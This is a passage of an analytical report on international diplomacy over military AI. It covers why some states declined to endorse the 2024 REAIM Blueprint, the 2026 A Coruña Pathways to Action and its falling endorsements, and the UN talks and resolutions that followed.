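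The Blueprint would have constrained China very little. It is non-binding, and the United States, France and the United Kingdom endorsed it without giving up their own programmes. China's position is stricter on paper in one respect, because its 2025 submission called on major powers to refrain from seeking "absolute military superiority" through AI. A government may still prefer its own principles to a text that other governments can cite against it, so the explanation remains possible. Herman also argued that China distrusts agreements it had no part in shaping, but China was among the 35 states that negotiated this one.

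Votes on autonomous weapons don't settle why some states withheld endorsement. China, India and Israel abstained on a General Assembly resolution about such weapons in December 2024, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. Their abstentions suggest that they were wary of new limits, but Ukraine, which had endorsed the Blueprint, also abstained.

China and the United States were already rivals in February 2023, when both endorsed the Call to Action. Their rivalry was surely part of the background in 2024, but an explanation of China's change of position must include something that changed between those dates.

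### A preference for the United Nations

China's own diplomacy did change. In October 2023 Xi put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative, and on 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that China drew attention to its initiative at the ministerial roundtable in Seoul, and infers that China prefers UN-led frameworks to agreements it considers Western-dominated.

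Official Chinese statements support that inference better than any other. Six weeks after the summit, Ambassador Shen (2024), in *Statement by Ambassador Shen Jian at the Thematic Debate*, backed a UN role on military AI and opposed "attempts of forming exclusive groups", without naming any group. In the UN's translation of its 2025 submission, China calls for governance frameworks based on "universal participation". The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' own English version, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), has "broad participation" instead. The summit, which included more than 90 countries but excluded Russia, was broad without being universal. Shen used the universal standard again at UN talks in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

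A preference for the UN makes China's decision understandable but does not fully explain it either. China had endorsed a text from the same forum in 2023, and a state can support both the UN and REAIM, as the Netherlands and South Korea did.

Other states also prefer to make rules through the UN. Egypt called the UN and its disarmament bodies "the only effective and inclusive platform" for doing so. The Secretary-General's report also records a concern that initiatives outside the UN did not take every state's views into account, but does not attribute it to particular states.

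Carnegie Council suggested a different disagreement, over the idea of "responsible AI", with democracies taking a more values-driven approach than authoritarian states. Iran's submission supports part of this, since Iran rejected "responsible application" as too abstract and proposed "peaceful application" instead. But India and Israel are not authoritarian states, and China, India and Israel all use the word "responsible" for their own policies.

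### Paragraph 6 and export controls

Paragraph 6 supports measures to keep harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors", which China could have read as approval of Western technology restrictions. In the First Committee, China's representative complained that export controls may affect a small share of world trade but can cover exactly the advanced equipment developing countries need. In November 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs criticised "a handful of countries" for severing supply chains.

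However, paragraph 6 also protects access to civilian benefits, and in its own submission China similarly asks states to reduce proliferation risks without hindering peaceful uses. Pakistan, which had endorsed the Blueprint, criticised export controls in the same First Committee debate as China.

The explanation fits India even less well. India abstained on a Chinese resolution about the peaceful use of technology. It argued that non-proliferation duties require controls on some transfers and that "undue tinkering" with the existing balance would be risky.

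### Slow clearance at home

Some governments may simply have lacked time to approve the text. This is most plausible for small states outside the group of 35, whose officials may have had to consult several ministries about a document they had not negotiated. No government is known to have given this reason. If it were common, more late endorsements should have followed, but the highest published count is 63, only two more than on the day of the summit. Slow clearance is a poor explanation for China, which helped to negotiate the text.

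### The hosts' reply

The hosts did not publicly explain the refusals. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported the 61 supporters and presented the Blueprint as a collective achievement, without commenting on the states that stayed out. Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, was more open, saying that the whole world would never be on board and calling how to deal with states that do not comply "a complicated dilemma", DW reported.

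Brekelmans later wrote on X that principles and agreements were needed "to confront countries that break rules". A government that expected to be confronted would have had some reason not to endorse the Blueprint.

The hosts responded by taking the subject to the UN. South Korea had planned to raise the Blueprint at the General Assembly, hoping to draw in more countries, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. When the First Committee took up the resolution, the Dutch representative called for an approach that considered as many positions as possible. The South Korean delegate said the aim was to bring many countries into the dialogue.

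## What have the endorsements led to?

Most of the visible results so far are diplomatic. States that endorsed the Blueprint have led further UN resolutions on military AI, held a second round of regional consultations and met for a third summit in A Coruña. There is much less evidence of change inside defence ministries. Fewer states endorsed the A Coruña text than had endorsed the Blueprint.

### National measures

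The Blueprint's effect on national policy is hard to trace because endorsers don't have to report on what they do. Many of the measures it mentions also predate the Seoul summit, and Additional Protocol I and the American Political Declaration had already called for some of them. A new legal-review procedure or training course therefore counts as a result of the Blueprint only if the government itself says it is.

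UNIDIR (2026) launched *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, a report on existing national policies and good practices, at the A Coruña summit. It also covers how states can apply responsible AI principles when they buy systems, respond to incidents and manage crises. Such policies show that governments are working on military AI governance, but not that the Blueprint prompted the policies.

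In paragraph 7 of the REAIM Pathways to Action, the 2026 text from A Coruña, the endorsers said they were "convinced that the time has come to take steps towards operationalization" of the principles in the two earlier texts. This suggests that much of the Blueprint had yet to be carried out.

The United Kingdom has endorsed all three REAIM texts. Yet Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that its new government had "doubled down on its ambitions for AI" and called for safeguards to match.

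In paragraph 10 of the Blueprint, endorsers committed to further discussions, and this commitment can be roughly checked. The UN Secretary-General then received views on military AI from 31 states. Three of them, China, India and Israel, are not endorsers, so at most 28 of the Blueprint's 61 endorsers replied. A written reply is only one way of joining a discussion, but it is among the easiest. A similar request about autonomous weapons in 2024 drew 73 replies. In a chapter of SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, Palayer, Bruun and Vincent Boulanin write that this suggests states have more capacity, or at least more developed positions, on autonomous weapons.

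### Harjani's criticism and the case for norms

Four months after the Seoul summit, Harjani argued that the Blueprint would not advance the governance of military AI unless countries committed resources to it. It contained no guidance on implementation, and no institution existed through which states could organise or pay for the work. Harjani proposed several remedies:

- The five co-hosts of the Seoul summit could each lead a working group on a particular issue.
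- Endorsing states could fund a wider mandate for GC REAIM, so that the commission would support implementation as well as the development of norms.
- The regional consultations could become permanent, and regional organisations could help to implement the text.

Harjani thought that governments might fund regional work more readily because they have more influence over it than over a global institution. But ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional organisation, prefers not to interfere in its members' internal affairs, which would complicate initiatives such as legal reviews.

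Only the regional proposal has made visible progress. UNIDIR designed and ran a second round of consultations in 2025, and Kenya hosted the African meeting again. In the Pathways to Action, states did not create working groups, give GC REAIM a new mandate, or promise money. Harjani's criticism of the Blueprint therefore also applies to its successor.

Harjani still considered the Blueprint an important step. A binding agreement may not come soon, if at all, so limits on military AI may depend on norms (shared expectations about how states should behave). A non-binding text can strengthen a norm by recording that many governments accept it. Governments don't need a budget for this, but they do have to keep citing the same standards.

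There is some sign that the endorsements have influenced states' positions. In the Secretary-General's 2025 report, many states called for governance that is flexible, balanced and realistic, the same three adjectives the Blueprint uses. They also wanted systems whose output people can explain and trace, which principle (f) of the Blueprint also calls for.

However, some of the Blueprint's language is older than the Blueprint. In June 2026 India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, told a UN meeting that accountability for decisions on the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", as NDTV reported. This is almost exactly principle (c) of the Blueprint, which India did not endorse, but the UN expert group on autonomous weapons had already agreed on nearly the same sentence in 2019. The Blueprint helped to repeat this widely accepted norm but did not create it.

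### What GC REAIM recommended

GC REAIM published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025, and South Korea launched it at a UN Security Council debate on AI that month. RSIS compared the report's five core recommendations with the Pathways to Action and found that states had taken up two.

| GC REAIM's recommendation | Taken up in the Pathways to Action? |
|---|---|
| Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law | Yes |
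| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life | Yes |
| Conclude a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Establish a permanent dialogue mechanism | No |
| Develop a central expert network to share knowledge for capacity-building | No, although paragraph 24 supports knowledge-sharing hubs and contact directories |

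The two recommendations that states took up required little of them, because the Blueprint already contained both ideas. The other three would have required a treaty, a new forum or money. States adopted the commission's phrase "responsible by design" in paragraph 9, to describe applying the principles from the earliest planning stage. But in paragraph 4 they only "take note" of the report and its recommendations.

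RSIS finds it unsurprising that the 2026 Pathways to Action does not mention nuclear weapons, since nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. This explains the lack of a treaty commitment better than it explains the complete omission, because France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States had all endorsed a paragraph on human control over nuclear decisions in Seoul.

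A UN General Assembly vote in December 2025 also casts doubt on how far these states' support extends. The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Pakistan abstained, while France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, although human control over nuclear decisions was their own declared policy. The three may have objected to the resolution's scope, since it covered whole command systems and paragraph 5 of the Blueprint covers only "critical" actions.

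### The A Coruña text and its endorsers

The organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to 4–5 February 2026. Its outcome text is non-binding, like the Blueprint, and again takes the form of an invitation to all stakeholders. But several of its 28 paragraphs are more concrete than anything in the Blueprint:

- **Legal review (16):** States should conduct reviews of AI-enabled weapons, consistent with their existing obligations. The Blueprint only encouraged them to develop procedures.
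- **Testing (15):** Testing requirements should be part of military doctrine and procurement, and each system should have defined uses for which it has passed tests.
- **Records (18):** States should keep audit trails and have ways to report incidents.
- **Administration (21):** Each government should consider a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer.
- **Confidence-building (23):** Suggested measures include table-top exercises, visits to facilities and arrangements for communication in a crisis.

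Paragraph 14 adds risk assessments before deployment, with regular updates. Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, praised the Blueprint in 2024 for its detail on risk assessment and confidence-building, but that description fits this text much better than the Blueprint.

The Pathways to Action also gives companies a larger role. At the summit, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for firms that supply military AI, with collaborators from organizations including Microsoft and Hitachi America.

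Fewer states supported the new text. On the final day, 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed it (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later reached 45. Ten states joined after the summit, compared with two at most after Seoul. Slow domestic approval probably explains some of the endorsements missing on the last day in A Coruña, although it was a weak explanation for those missing in 2024.

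Since 61 states endorsed the Blueprint and 45 endorsed the later Pathways to Action, at least 16 Blueprint endorsers did not endorse the Pathways. Only two of these, the United States and Brunei, can be named, because no full list of the Blueprint's 2024 endorsers exists. The other 16 confirmed endorsers of the Blueprint, counting Italy and Greece, all endorsed the Pathways too.

| States | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
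|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Kenya, Pakistan, Philippines, Ukraine | Not on the list | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not on the list |
| Brunei | Not on the list | Endorsed | Not on the list |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Not on the list |
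| India, Israel | Not on the list | Did not endorse | Not on the list |
| Austria, Hungary, Ireland | Not on the list | Unknown | Endorsed |

Of the 57 states on the complete Dutch list of 2023 Call to Action endorsers, 33 endorsed the Pathways to Action and 24 did not. Support fell most in the Middle East and North Africa, where only one of the eight earlier endorsers, Morocco, endorsed again. Nine European states also did not endorse the Pathways, including Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. Some of the 24 may have already dropped out in Seoul, as China did.

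Twelve states on the 2026 list had not endorsed in 2023. Four of them had joined in Seoul, as the table shows. The other eight are Albania, Austria, Ghana, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Panama and Senegal, and each of them could have joined at either summit.

### Why support fell

Several attendees and delegates told Waldersee that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. This might explain the absence of Poland and the Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia. But all four had co-sponsored the 2025 UN resolution on military AI despite American opposition, so they were not simply following the United States. Finland, which also borders Russia, endorsed the text.

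Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, instead told Waldersee that the count was lower because some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This explanation fits the differences between the two texts. It also means the lower count is an imperfect measure of support for the Blueprint, since a government could accept its general principles and still hesitate over audit trails and incident reports.

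Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. RSIS adds that REAIM lost momentum because of the postponement, and that disputes over Greenland, Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies had divided the United States and Europe. It rejects the idea that the UN process drew states away from REAIM, because the Netherlands and South Korea lead both. That argument is incomplete, because another government could decide that it needs only one of the two processes even if the founders see them as complementary.

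None of these is an official American explanation. The United States had already changed its position before the summit. It neither opposed nor abstained on the UN's 2024 resolution on military AI, but it voted against the 2025 one. Palayer and Bruun attribute a similar change on autonomous weapons partly to the new administration in Washington. The American refusal in A Coruña was therefore probably part of a wider change of policy and had less to do with particular paragraphs.

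### Earlier endorsements and the next summit

The United States did not withdraw its 2024 endorsement by staying off the 2026 list, because the Pathways to Action does not replace the Blueprint. Paragraph 7 of the Pathways builds on both earlier texts, and paragraph 26 calls for raising awareness of all three in industry. A government that no longer supported the Blueprint would have to say so. But the Blueprint is not legally binding, so its effect depends on governments' willingness to honour it, and American votes at the UN since 2025 give other states reason to doubt that the United States is willing.

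The A Coruña summit ended with no successor announced, and RSIS thought it unclear whether there would be one. Kenya has since taken on the fourth summit. RSIS argued that a further summit may need to shift from outcome documents to concrete ways to implement safeguards.

### The UN talks of 2026

The first UN meeting devoted to military AI as a whole took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The General Assembly had called for it in its second resolution on the subject, which passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, opened the talks to all states and to academics, companies and civil society groups. The mix of participants resembled that of a REAIM summit, except that Russia could take part alongside China and India. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the United States did not attend.

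The agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), began with the Assembly's resolution and the Secretary-General's report. The Blueprint was not the basis for the discussion, but many of its subjects came up. Experts described decision-support software that recommends courses of action to commanders, and the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Participants worried about escalation, civilian casualties and compliance with international humanitarian law, and many insisted that people must make decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

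Much of the Blueprint's agenda also appears in the Secretary-General's report. States' priorities for future talks included several topics from the Blueprint: data governance, confidence-building measures, capacity-building, regional dialogue and AI systems that directly support combat operations.

Agreeing on what to do about these subjects was harder. Klare reports that participants in Geneva considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus, and Russia firmly opposed anything binding, but most agreed that further consultations would be useful. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, saw a chance to bring the scattered initiatives together in a single, more permanent forum. They expected this to be difficult because so many initiatives already exist and the great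 powers are reluctant to make rules together.

On 30 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee approved a third Dutch and South Korean resolution, with 171 states in favour (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). It provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. If the dialogue becomes a regular meeting, it will come close to the permanent dialogue mechanism that GC REAIM recommended and that states left out of the Pathways to Action.

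Support in the First Committee has grown slightly each year, from 165 votes in 2024 to 166 in 2025 and 171 in 2026, while the number of REAIM endorsers has fallen. Both can happen because a vote for more dialogue commits a government to much less than endorsing the Pathways to Action does. States are still far from binding rules even on autonomous weapons, which they have discussed for far longer. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers led to a weakened agreement in November 2026. The agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.
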